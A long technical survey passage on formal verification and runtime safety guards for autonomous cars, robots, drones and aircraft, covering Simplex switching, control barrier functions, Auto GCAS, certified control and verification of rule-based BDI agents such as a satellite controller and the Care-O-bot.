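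*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) examines another part of Alice, the software that passed commands to its actuators. It applies model checking, which explores every state of a finite model, to requirements such as "after a pause command, the vehicle eventually pauses" (unless it has been disabled). As with the robot's stop command, this requirement needs a deadline to be useful in an emergency.

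### Generating, proving or monitoring the code

Engineers can avoid translating between model and program by generating the program from the model. Ishii cites a project that formalised traffic rules in a theorem prover and generated monitors from them. Engineers still have to trust the generator, the compiler and any other software the generated program uses. The model must also specify every choice the program makes. The simpler Autoware model allows many accelerations at each step, so somebody would have to add a rule for picking one.

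Another way is to prove properties of the code itself. One team that Ishii cites used a tool called CBMC to do this for an adaptive cruise control program. This can catch ordinary programming mistakes, but Ishii notes that the method treats driving as a series of separate steps, whereas a hybrid model also covers the motion between them. The method also requires access to the code. Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024), in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, point out that a car's modules often come from different companies, some of them competitors, that do not disclose how the modules work.

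A monitor can check such modules because it needs only their inputs and outputs. Burgio and colleagues propose that suppliers state what each module assumes and guarantees. Engineers would prove that the modules fit together, and monitors would check those assumptions and guarantees while the car drives. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) describes a similar combination of proof and monitoring for a simulated Mars rover, in which a monitor checks an assumption about the rover's surroundings that a Dafny proof depends on.

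ModelPlex, a 2016 method, derives monitors from models in differential dynamic logic and proves the monitors correct. For the robot approaching the wall, one monitor would check that each chosen speed passes the test, and another would check that the model allows the next measured distance. The robot can refuse a speed that fails, but by the time a distance fails, the robot's behavior has already departed from the model, so the designers need a safety margin and a fallback. Ishii wrote the Autoware monitors by hand on the same principle and ran them only on recordings, so they could not have stopped a car. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses ModelPlex to safeguard a car controlled by a neural network.

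Monitors depend on accurate measurements. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) addresses this problem for systems whose state is only partly visible. But monitoring has an advantage over the other two methods because it also tests the physical assumptions. No proof about the grasping software could have shown that the gripper was too weak.

### Proofs written by AI

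Formal verification takes time and specialist knowledge, and Burgio and colleagues count both among the main obstacles to its use. Language models can now do much of this work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether they could write a program from a formal specification and prove it correct. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the benchmark has more than 12,000 problems and is the largest of its kind. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the models filled in missing code and proofs, received the verifier's error messages, and could try again a fixed number of times.

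At least one of the models solved 82 percent of the problems in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 percent in Lean, a proof assistant. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs that lacked only their proof annotations, the best model's score rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent in September 2025. Those models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and current ones are much stronger.

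*A benchmark for vericoding* attributes part of the gap between Dafny and Verus scores to machine-level details. Verus proofs must account for numbers that grow too large for the computer to store, while Dafny uses idealised mathematical numbers. A high Dafny score is therefore weaker evidence about software that runs on a robot than a high Verus score.

Proofs that take less work would still help robot developers. Farrell and colleagues found that choosing invariants in Dafny often takes an experienced user. Ishii had to redo the earlier ground-robot proofs from scratch because newer versions of KeYmaera X no longer included some of the proof steps they relied on. Developers who frequently update their software could use AI to repair proofs after each change.

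Every problem in the benchmark starts from an existing specification. A verifier rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, but it accepts a precise specification of the wrong thing. One requirement for the debris arm was "several candidate grasping points", but its formal version required only that the number of candidates be at least zero, which is true of any program. Another set a minimum distance of 1 centimetre from the nozzle's edge, but its formal version required exactly 1 centimetre. An AI could prove that a program meets both formal versions without anyone noticing that they differ from the English requirements.

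As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the work will probably go into writing and checking specifications and, for robots and cars, into measuring the physical facts that proofs depend on, such as how firmly a gripper can hold or how quickly a van can steer.

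## A checked component that guards an unchecked one

Much of the software in an autonomous car or robot has no exact specification, so engineers cannot prove it correct, however easy proofs become. They can instead leave that software unproved and add a small, simple component that takes control before the software can cause harm. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, gives the example of the Boeing 777. The aircraft's main flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

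### Switching while recovery is still possible

The general form of this design is the Simplex architecture. An unverified controller does the normal work and may contain neural networks. A verified controller is less capable, but engineers can prove what it does. A switch selects which of the two controls the machine.

The designers define a safe region S, a set of states that excludes collisions and other unsafe outcomes. They then find a smaller set inside S, the recovery region R, from which the verified controller can always keep the machine in S. The unverified controller controls the machine while its state is inside R, and the verified controller takes over when the state reaches the boundary of R.

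Software checks the state only at intervals, say every T seconds, and the machine could leave R between two checks. The switch should therefore accept a command u in state x only if

Reach(x, u, T) ⊆ R

where Reach(x, u, T) is the set of all states the machine might pass through in the next T seconds if it carries out u. If the command fails this test, the verified controller takes over at once.

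The proof assumes that the machine starts in R. If a command passes the test, the machine will still be in R at the next check. If a command fails, the machine has not yet left R, so the verified controller can keep it in S. The proof does not depend on how the unverified controller chooses its commands.

Suppose a car is driving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, and its brakes can slow it at a rate b. The verified controller brakes as hard as it can, so R contains the states in which d is at least v²/(2b). At 18 m/s with braking of 6 m/s², the car needs 27 metres to stop, so it has 3 metres to spare if the obstacle is 30 metres away.

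Suppose the switch checks every 0.1 seconds and the planner commands the car to hold its speed. Holding speed until the next check would use up 1.8 of the 3 metres, so the switch accepts the command. At the next check only 1.2 metres are left, so the switch rejects the same command. The car brakes fully and stops 1.2 metres from the obstacle.

The designers also have to decide when the planner gets control back. If the switch returns it as soon as the danger has passed, the two controllers may alternate forever and the car may never arrive. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* gives two remedies and proves that they work. The designers can limit the number of switches and leave the verified controller in charge once the limit is reached. Or they can require the verified controller to keep control for a minimum time after each takeover, and permanently after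 a deadline.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch leaves the planner alone until the last moment and then brakes fully. A control barrier function lets the guard intervene earlier and more gently. It is a function h of the machine's state that is positive while there is room to spare and zero at the edge of the recovery region. For the car, h is the spare distance:

h = d − v²/(2b)

The guard, which engineers call a safety filter, limits how fast h may fall:

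dh/dt ≥ −αh

The rate constant α determines how much of the spare distance the car may use up per second. The spare distance h may fall quickly when it is large, but must not fall when it is zero. Under this rule, h never drops below its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt), so a car that starts with some spare distance always has some left.

If the car brakes at rate u, the distance shrinks by v metres every second, while the stopping distance shrinks by vu/b. The rule becomes

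−v + vu/b ≥ −αh

For the car above, v is 18 m/s, b is 6 m/s² and h is 3 metres. With α at 1 per second, −18 + 3u must be at least −3, so the car must brake at 5 m/s² or more. The filter raises a planner command of 2 m/s² to 5, the smallest change that satisfies the rule, and passes a command of 5.5 unchanged.

At 10 m/s and the same distance, the car needs only 8.3 metres to stop and has 21.7 to spare. The rule would then allow it to accelerate at up to 7 m/s², so the filter does not intervene in ordinary driving.

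The choice of α is a trade-off between braking harder now and braking harder later. At 5 per second, the car travelling at 18 m/s would have to brake at only 1 m/s² for now, but harder soon afterwards. Whatever the value of α, the rule never requires more than 6 m/s² as long as h is not negative. A filter that could require more braking than the car can produce could not guarantee safety.

The guarantee also depends on b. If a slippery road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 40.5 metres to stop. The filter still calculates 3 metres to spare, but the car hits the obstacle at 9 m/s or more.

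Few machines have a recovery region that can be written in one line. For the rest, engineers can use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, in which a computer works backwards from the failure states. For every state, it calculates how close the machine would come to failure under the best possible control from then on. The computation grows very quickly with the number of quantities that describe the machine's state, so researchers often train a neural network to approximate the result. The guard then contains a learned component too, and a proof has to cover the network's errors.

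### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

The longest record of such a guard in real use comes from military aviation. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have fainted under high acceleration, lost their bearings or fixed their attention on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics that attribute 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes. It works much like a Simplex switch, with the human pilot as the unverified controller.

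According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the system continuously predicts the aircraft's trajectory and compares it with a terrain profile drawn from stored elevation data. As soon as the predicted trajectory touches the profile, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground.

According to Lockheed Martin, Auto GCAS has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same totals when announcing that Israel's F-16s would receive the system. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will also begin fitting it to two of its aircraft types.

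Counting saves requires judging what would have happened without the system. Thuloweit describes a trainee who fainted during a turn and woke to see the ground approaching fast. Auto GCAS had already begun its recovery when the trainee pulled up as well. For the F-22, which has a different version of the system, Lockheed Martin counts one of three incidents as a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counts all three, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

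Crash rates are better evidence than a list of saves. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study sponsored by the US aviation regulator, states that Auto GCAS significantly reduced ground collisions in military fighters after systems that relied on the pilot to react had not reduced them enough. Those earlier systems fell short partly because pilots often ignore or switch off systems that warn them needlessly.

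The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" first among their three principles, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended partly on whether it avoided needless interventions and whether its manoeuvre resembled what they would have done themselves.

A strong recovery manoeuvre lets the system wait longer before it intervenes. Gravity offsets 1 g of any pull-up, so a 5-g pull leaves 4 g to stop the descent and a 2-g pull leaves 1 g. From the same shallow dive, an aircraft loses about four times as much height with the weaker pull, so the system has to start it earlier, when the pilot may still have the situation under control. This is a problem for light aircraft, because certified autopilots generally stay below 2 g. But LeClair and colleagues report that a system may need much less force than engineers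 had thought if it can choose among several escape routes, such as turning away from a mountain as well as climbing over it.

LeClair and colleagues base this on 53 flights, totalling 61.3 hours, in a research aircraft with a commercial autopilot. The system avoided terrain in re-creations of real crashes and rarely intervened needlessly. The flights also revealed critical deficiencies in the collision-avoidance software. To limit the harm such a fault could do, they want the autopilot to stay independent of the guard. The autopilot then moves the controls only at its normal rates, whatever the guard commands, and the pilot can disconnect both.

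### Safety filters on cars, drones and legged robots

Experiments with safety filters on autonomous machines are more recent and much smaller. Most compare the same machine with and without a filter, or with different filters.

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) reports a test of whether a filter can restrain a controller that is trying to break the rule. A professional driver in a full-size electric car tried to steer out of a marked corridor on a closed test surface. The filter changed the driver's command in 84.1 percent of the measurements taken while the car was moving. This figure measures how often the filter acted, so it is not a success rate. Near the edge of the safe region, most interventions reversed the direction of steering. A filter that acted this often in normal driving would be unusable.

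*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) uses a poorly trained neural network as the driver. In four traffic scenarios with five runs each, the network hit the edge of the road between 7 and 28.6 times on average without the filter, and never with it. The result supports the main claim for this architecture, that safety need not depend on the quality of the driver, although the road edge was stationary and the filter was given its exact position.

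A slippery surface causes more trouble. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) tested a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, on a course 3 metres long and 1 metre wide, with a sideways-sloping ramp covered in slippery plates. With an ordinary barrier filter, which assumed that nothing would push the robot off its planned path, the robot repeatedly slid out of the permitted area, much as it did without a filter. A second filter, which allowed for random disturbances, kept it inside in four out of five runs. External cameras tracked the robot's position throughout, and it would not have them in an unfamiliar building.

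Response speed also matters. In *Layered Safety* (2026), researchers rolled up to three balls at a Go2 at up to 1.5 m/s. One filter planned ahead but updated its commands too slowly for the robot to dodge reliably. Another reacted quickly but produced inefficient movements. Combining the two gave the highest success rate in every test, including one in which a yoga ball rolled towards a humanoid robot.

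*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a wheeled delivery robot that avoided pedestrians using only its own sensors and computer. It had no collisions, though its learned barrier value did not always stay positive. An extra buffer around the robot prevented contact while its safety filter restored the value. A small drone with a similar filter flew safely among five moving obstacles in a single flight. The researchers call that flight a demonstration, not a statistical comparison.

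These tests show that filters can run fast enough on real machines and often prevent failures, but they involve too few runs to estimate how often a filter would fail in a year of service. They also show that a proof about a barrier function needs margins for whatever the model leaves out, such as a slope, a delay or an error in a neural network.

### Why a simple monitor is hard to build for a car

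Auto GCAS can rely on stored elevation data because terrain does not move, but a car's guard needs current data on where obstacles are. In a standard Simplex design, the verified controller gets this data from the main perception system, so if that system fails to detect a pedestrian, neither controller accounts for them. The obvious solution seems to be giving the guard its own, simpler perception system.

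Chow and colleagues considered this and concluded that it would not work. They argue that a monitor should meet three demands:

- It is verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for engineers to prove correct or test exhaustively.
- It is honest, meaning it intervenes only when the planned action would be dangerous.
- It is sound, meaning it keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions.

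A monitor can achieve any two of verifiability, soundness and honesty. One that never lets the car move is verifiable and sound, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and honest. A monitor that is both sound and honest must distinguish real dangers from harmless objects about as well as the main system does, and software that can do this is too complex to verify.

A simple monitor might brake whenever at least 10 percent of the lidar points come from something close. It would miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10 percent of the view. A lower threshold would let it catch the motorcycle, but it would also brake for snowflakes. Filtering out the snow first would solve this but make the monitor complicated.

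Chow and colleagues apply the same scheme to existing systems. Automatic emergency braking, now common in ordinary cars, may act too late to prevent a crash, so it is not sound. A monitor that applies the RSS distance to the output of the full perception system can be honest and sound, but engineers cannot verify the perception system.

This argument is a judgement about present technology, so someone could refute it by building a small, verifiable perception system that performs well enough. It is also weaker for machines in simpler surroundings. In a fenced warehouse aisle, a robot could stop for anything its laser scanner detects within a metre, and few people would mind the occasional needless stop.

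### Checking evidence instead of looking again

Chow and colleagues propose that the main system should do the difficult work and prove its conclusion to the monitor. For each proposed action, it submits a certificate containing the action, sensor readings it has selected and, where necessary, an interpretation of them. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically so that the main system cannot invent them. The monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence does not support it.

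The design relies on checking an answer, which is often much easier than finding it. A lidar point is physical evidence that nothing blocked the laser beam between the sensor and the surface that reflected it. If the certificate contains points spaced closely across the lane, all beyond the car's stopping distance, the lane holds no obstacle larger than the gaps between them. The main system can use any method to remove snowflakes from the data. If it removes a real obstacle by mistake, the obstacle leaves a gap in the points and the monitor rejects the certificate.

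The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the monitor correctly let the car proceed. Then they used plastic cables to represent fallen branches and altered the main system so that it misclassified the cables as snow. The monitor found the gaps and stopped the car. The monitor's code was 82 lines long, while the main system needed 2,231 lines for even a basic snow filter.

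A second certificate covered lane markings. The monitor checked whether the proposed lines were parallel and the right distance apart, and whether they matched bright edges in a signed camera image. On recordings from cars using openpilot, a driver-assistance system, it caught several mistakes, each of which openpilot corrected within seconds. The monitor also rejected correct lines when the paint was badly faded or other cars hid them. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for traffic.

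Lines that look like lane lines in a camera image may not be on the road. A Tesla on Autopilot nearly hit a concrete barrier, presumably because its software mistook a reflection along the barrier for a lane line. Chow and colleagues reproduced the situation with one strip of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform. A certificate that combined camera and lidar data exposed the error, because the lidar points on the raised strip were not at ground level. This check relied on the main system to identify the ground correctly, so it still required trusting part of the perception software.

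The lidar certificate proves less at longer distances. With the settings Chow and colleagues describe, it rules out obstacles wider than 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres. At 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 mph, it rules out only those wider than 90 centimetres, so the monitor could miss a motorcycle. The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and thin horizontal objects such as parking barriers may fall between the lidar's scan lines.

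A more basic limit is that the certificate describes the lane as it is now. In Santa Monica, the lane in front of the robotaxi was clear until the girl came out from behind the SUV, so a valid certificate could have shown a clear lane a moment earlier. To cover her, the certificate would have needed an argument about the places the sensors could not see and how fast somebody might emerge from them.

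### Choosing what to do next

When a monitor rejects an action, the machine needs an alternative. For the car approaching an obstacle, the alternative was to brake. Choosing one is harder when the monitor detects a fault in the machine itself, such as weakened brakes.

Suppose the car's braking falls from 6 to 4 m/s². The simplest response is to put the new value into the barrier function, which makes the car brake earlier. This works if the car still has room to stop. At 18 m/s it needs 40.5 metres, so if the obstacle is 30 metres away, the update comes too late. The designers could have the car test its brakes regularly while the road is clear. They would also have to decide how weak the brakes can get before the car should avoid fast roads, and before it should stop driving altogether. Leahy and colleagues note that researchers have done less work on specifying reasonable behaviour for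 such cases than for normal operation.

The same choice arises when a car leaves its operational design domain. Some limits are easy to check, because the car can compare its position, speed and the time of day with a list. But it has to infer whether the road is icy or the rain is too heavy, often using sensors that the weather is degrading.

Even a correct alarm can have two explanations. If a car slides further than its model predicts, the road may be icier than the car was designed for, or the road may be within the permitted conditions and the tyre model may be wrong. The car should leave a road that is too icy, but if the tyre model is wrong, every car in the fleet may have the same fault on ordinary roads. Leahy and colleagues want methods that can distinguish these cases, and observe that neither runtime monitors nor techniques for detecting unfamiliar data were designed to do so.

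Certified control offers a partial answer, because the rules for an acceptable certificate also define the conditions that the designers considered. Outside those conditions, the main system will probably fail to produce a valid certificate and the monitor will intervene. The monitor can therefore detect that something is wrong, but it can't identify the problem.

### A pull-over manoeuvre with two levels of guarantee

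Stopping in its lane is a poor fallback for a car on a motorway, because another vehicle may hit it. Reaching the hard shoulder is better but depends more on the surrounding traffic. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* addresses this with two verified controllers, one guarding the other.

The first controller changes lanes and stops at a chosen place on the shoulder. Its proof guarantees that the car arrives there without a collision, but only if the surrounding vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, a second controller takes over and maintains the RSS distance to the vehicles ahead. It guarantees that the car will not hit them, though the car may never reach the shoulder. When the surrounding vehicles return to a constant speed, the first controller can resume.

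The researchers tried the design in simulation with an experimental planner from Mazda. There were no collisions, and the car reached its stopping place in every run in which the other vehicles did not brake. In two runs, another vehicle braked while the car was still accelerating in its original lane to merge. The second controller took over and slowed the car in that lane. Once the other vehicle stopped braking, the first controller resumed and brought the car to its stopping place. In one of these runs the car merged in front of a vehicle as originally planned, but in the other this was no longer safe, so it merged behind.

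The simulations confirm that the program follows the proof when traffic meets the proof's assumptions. The weaker guarantee still assumes that nobody hits the car from behind, which is less certain the more suddenly the car brakes.

### Machines that are not safe when they stop

A robot arm can stop, but a drone that loses power crashes. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS and the radio signal may fail. If the signal fails, the drone retraces its path and lands where it started. This fallback can't be a much simpler program than normal flight because it needs nearly all the same things, including sensors good enough to avoid the walls. A crash in a mine might cause a fire or an explosion.

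Legged robots have a similar problem. A humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting the power makes it fall. If a robot 1.5 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at more than 6 m/s. The separation formula for robot arms has no term for this, because it assumes that a stopped robot stays where it is. A humanoid would need an additional margin equal to its height, or a fallback in which it sits or kneels down under power. With a powered fallback, engineers would also have to verify the battery, the joints and the balancing software. A separate standard for robots that need active control to stay upright, ISO 25785-1, was still in preparation in 2025.

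In some movements, the robot can't safely stop at any point. For a jump, the recovery region therefore has to include the landing. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compares three filters for a Go2 robot jumping across a 25-centimetre gap, using 1,000 simulated attempts for each. A filter designed only to avoid failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. One also designed to reach the far side often got it across, but the robot could then fall while landing. The most successful filter allowed the jump only if the robot could cross, land and remain stable afterwards, and it also worked on the physical robot.

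Researchers now run similar tests on humanoids. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) tested every filter on a Unitree G1 with a bin in its path, using the same ten arrangements. It recorded collisions, the robot's speed and how often the filter intervened, so a filter could not score well just by keeping the robot still.

Farrell and colleagues explain that the nuclear industry uses little AI because developers find it hard to show that it is safe. The wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites can stop without falling over, and the proposed design of its separate safety system includes spare components in case one fails. Because the safety system is physically separate, a crashed computer or a bad software update in the control system cannot disable it. The separation gives less protection if both systems rely on the same kind of sensor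 and radiation damages it in both.

Stopping also has a drawback here. If the robot halts permanently in a radioactive area, people may have to go in and fetch it, and the robot was meant to keep them out.

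## Decisions made by explicit goals and rules

A robot that should not halt in a radioactive room must choose another action, such as driving back, calling for help or finishing the job with a damaged wheel. Designers can give such choices to a separate program, called a rational agent, that uses explicit goals and rules, while other software handles steering and braking. Because the agent chooses among a limited number of options, engineers can check every choice it could make.

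*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) divides a machine that decides by explicit goals and rules into an agent, a control layer and the hardware. In an unmanned aircraft, the agent picks the destination and the autopilot flies there. The agent acts again only if the destination changes or something goes wrong. It rarely uses exact sensor readings. For example, the control layer might measure the fuel pressure continuously but report to the agent only that the pressure has fallen below a threshold.

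### Beliefs, goals and plans

Most rational agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A belief is a statement the program currently stores as true, such as "thruster x is broken", though it may be wrong. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the agent is now pursuing. The programmer writes plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of actions.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, give a short program for adaptive cruise control. It has the goal of driving at the speed limit and receives four possible beliefs from the rest of the car: "safe" (the vehicle ahead is far enough away), "at speed limit", "driver accelerates" and "driver brakes". In slightly simplified form, its plans are:

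| Trigger | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of reaching the speed limit | "safe", and the driver is using neither pedal | Accelerate, then wait |
| Goal of reaching the speed limit | The condition above is false | Wait until it is true |
| "at speed limit" becomes true | "safe", and the driver is using neither pedal | Hold the speed |
| "safe" becomes false | The driver is not braking | Brake |
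| "driver accelerates" becomes true | "safe", and the driver is not braking | Accelerate |
| "driver brakes" becomes true | None | Brake |

Dennis and colleagues proved this property of the program:

□(accelerate ⇒ B safe)

Here B means "the agent believes", so the car accelerates only when the agent believes that the distance is safe. Other researchers had already used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove that a car avoids hitting the one in front if it follows a distance rule much like that of RSS. The proof about the agent shows that the added goal of reaching the speed limit never makes the car accelerate against that rule. It does not cover the whole rule, because an agent that held its speed when it was too close would also satisfy the formula. Engineers would need a second property about braking.

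Explicit beliefs also let investigators establish why a machine acted as it did. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares two cars that break the speed limit. One has a wrong belief about the limit, and the other's agent concluded that speeding was the best way to avoid an accident. The first car needs a better map or camera, while the second may need different rules. Fisher, Dennis and Webster add that aircraft certification usually assumes that a well-informed pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, which engineers can check when an agent replaces the pilot.

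### Exploring every choice

The method of Fisher, Dennis and Webster has three main steps:

1. Write the agent and list every input it can receive.
2. Check the agent's choices for every combination of those inputs.
3. Add facts about the surroundings and derive claims about the whole system.

The second step uses program model checking, which explores every possible run of the program itself instead of a separate model of it. The agents are written in GWENDOLEN, a language for BDI agents, and the checker, AJPF, runs them on a modified Java virtual machine. Whenever the agent reads new inputs, the checker tries one combination, follows the run to its end, returns to the same point and tries the next. The cruise control agent's four yes-or-no inputs have 16 combinations, including the driver braking and accelerating at once, which a faulty sensor might report.

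Engineers can verify an agent's decisions without a model of the road, but they then prove only what the agent believes, not what actually happens. The usual safety property □¬bad becomes □B¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening, so a robot with a broken sensor could satisfy it while pushing somebody down the stairs.

The third step can recover a claim about the world. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent for a robot that searches a collapsed building, modeled as a nine-square grid. They proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. They then added three assumptions: the robot detects a person exactly when they are in the same square, its beliefs about its own position are correct, and the person stays still. Together these imply that the robot finds the person. The proof fails without the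 last assumption, because a survivor could crawl into a square the robot has already searched. Because the assumptions are listed, an engineer who knows that survivors move can see that the guarantee does not apply.

### Aircraft, satellites and platoons

Fisher, Dennis and Webster report a check of an agent for an unmanned aircraft against three of the Rules of the Air, which human pilots also follow. The aircraft must turn right if it is approaching another head-on, make all its turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and not taxi without permission. Read literally, the two turning rules conflict if aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome. The formal version avoids the conflict by applying the left-turn rule only to turns made for navigation. The agent satisfied all three properties, but they concern its beliefs. For example, it never believes it is taxiing without also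 believing it has clearance.

The method has also exposed faults in working software. Dennis and colleagues applied it to an agent that moves a satellite into formation and switches fuel lines if a thruster breaks. The software had already run in simulation and on hardware in a test facility, but the checker found cases in which information changed too quickly for the agent's plans, such as a thruster breaking again just after a repair. The programmers added plans to handle these cases. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe another fault, in which a satellite that received a new destination during a repair could try to move to two places at once. Testers would have found this fault only if they had sent the new destination at the right moment.

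Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, studied convoys in which a professional driver leads and the other vehicles follow automatically, about 5 metres apart. To let a vehicle join in the middle, the leader has another vehicle open a gap of about 17 metres and then sends its agreement. The joining driver changes lane by hand, then software takes over the speed, followed by the steering. The paper proves that the joining vehicle's software agent never starts the lane change unless it believes the leader has agreed, and never switches on automatic steering unless it believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front.

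AJPF could not check timing, and a whole platoon was too large for it, so the researchers built a simplified model of a leader and three followers by hand and checked it with Uppaal, a tool for timed systems. They proved that, in this model, a vehicle gets permission to join only after the gap has opened. AJPF checked each vehicle's decisions using the code that controls it, but the platoon result relies on somebody keeping the model consistent with that code.

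### The Care-O-bot study

The Care-O-bot is a home assistant robot with an arm and a tray. In a test house at the University of Hertfordshire, 31 default rules determined what it did, such as answering the doorbell or reporting an open fridge. Each rule had a priority from 0 to 90 and was marked to show whether a higher-priority rule could interrupt it. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues translated these rules by hand into a model with 130,593 reachable states and wrote seven properties for it, four of which they expected to be false.

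One of the four properties was that if the fridge is open and the user has not yet been alerted, the robot will eventually go to the living room and report it. The checker found this false in 11 seconds, because a rule with a higher priority, such as answering the door, can always take precedence. Once the robot selects the fridge rule, it finishes the job, since nothing may interrupt that rule. Another false property was that the robot eventually goes to the kitchen if the user tells it to. This failure matters more to the user, who may be waiting there.

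The result depends heavily on what the model allows to happen in the house. In an earlier model by the same group, the doorbell never rang and a simulated person triggered one rule at a time. When Dixon and colleagues instead let sensors take any value at any moment, they could not prove any of the properties proved with that model. But this is also unrealistic, because it allows the doorbell to ring forever. Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, looked for a compromise and refined their model of the resident three times. They started from a log of what people had done in the house, then let the same activities happen in any order, and finally let them overlap. A proof with such a model is more informative about ordinary days, but it does not cover a resident who does something missing from the log.

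### Verified ethical rules

The Care-O-bot's priorities are also judgements about what matters. Its 5 p.m. reminder to take medicine is interruptible and has priority 50, while its alert that the fridge has been open for more than 30 seconds has priority 60. The robot therefore interrupts the reminder to report the open fridge. A model checker can prove that the robot always follows this order, but the order may be wrong for somebody who needs the medicine.

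Designers can also write ethical principles into an agent and verify its choices against them. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), which Farrell and colleagues cite, Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster gave an agent an ethical policy for selecting plans and proved that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available, to the best of its beliefs.

Suppose an unmanned aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its policy ranks avoiding harm to people first, avoiding damage to property second and saving the aircraft third. It can land on a busy road, on a greenhouse or in a lake. Under this policy the lake is the right choice, since only the aircraft is lost. A model checker can go through every combination of available sites and show that the agent never picks the road while it believes that another site is free of people. The proof doesn't check whether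 the ranking is right or whether the agent is correct to believe that nobody is swimming in the lake.

People disagree about such rankings, and legal systems differ on them. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues mention that in Germany in 2020, drivers were not allowed to exceed the speed limit even to save a life, because speeding could endanger somebody else. Their framework does not cover what makes a decision good. But regulators and the public can read the ranking, and the proof assures them that the agent follows it. Designers could use the same kind of check to show that a car's agent obeys a rulebook like nuTonomy's.

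### Wrong beliefs and slow checks

The most serious objection is that an agent's beliefs come from unverified perception software, so it can steer into a cyclist the cameras missed without violating any proved property. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this. They want to establish that the agent never knowingly chooses a dangerous action, and to assess the accuracy of its beliefs separately. This is a sensible way for engineers to divide the work, but protecting the cyclist requires both parts to succeed.

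Dennis and colleagues propose theorems that use a stated sensor reliability, such as 98 percent, to derive how often the agent avoids believing that it is in a bad state. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes how to automatically translate agent programs into input for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The agent can also query the PRISM model while it operates, to compare the likely consequences of its options. But average reliability is a poor guide if sensor errors occur together, for example when fog hides every cyclist on the same morning.

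The other long-standing problem is the time that checks take:

| System | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite whose thrusters never fail | Reaches its position if its plans work | 33 | 10 seconds |
| Satellite with three thrusters that may fail | Reaches its position or detects a broken thruster, if planning works | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Agent of one platoon vehicle | Changes lane only with the leader's agreement | Not reported | About 12 hours |
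| Timed model of a platoon | Permission to join comes only after the gap has opened | Not reported | Under 3 seconds |
| Care-O-bot rules | Reports the open fridge once it has selected that rule | 130,593 | 12 seconds |

The Care-O-bot check was fast despite its many states because it used a simplified model. AJPF runs the real program, so each new state takes much longer to compute. Faster computers help only a little, because each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations at each step. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more inputs.

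The limit has already affected what engineers could verify. Kamali and colleagues wanted the platoon agent to keep the platoon safe during short radio delays and dissolve it after long ones. When they added these two procedures, AJPF could no longer verify any property, so the team left both out of the verified code. A platoon with 5-metre gaps depends on its radio link and would need these procedures if the link became slow.

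One remedy is to reuse earlier results. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) adds vehicle positions to the platoon study without invalidating the proofs about unchanged parts, so only the new components need checking.

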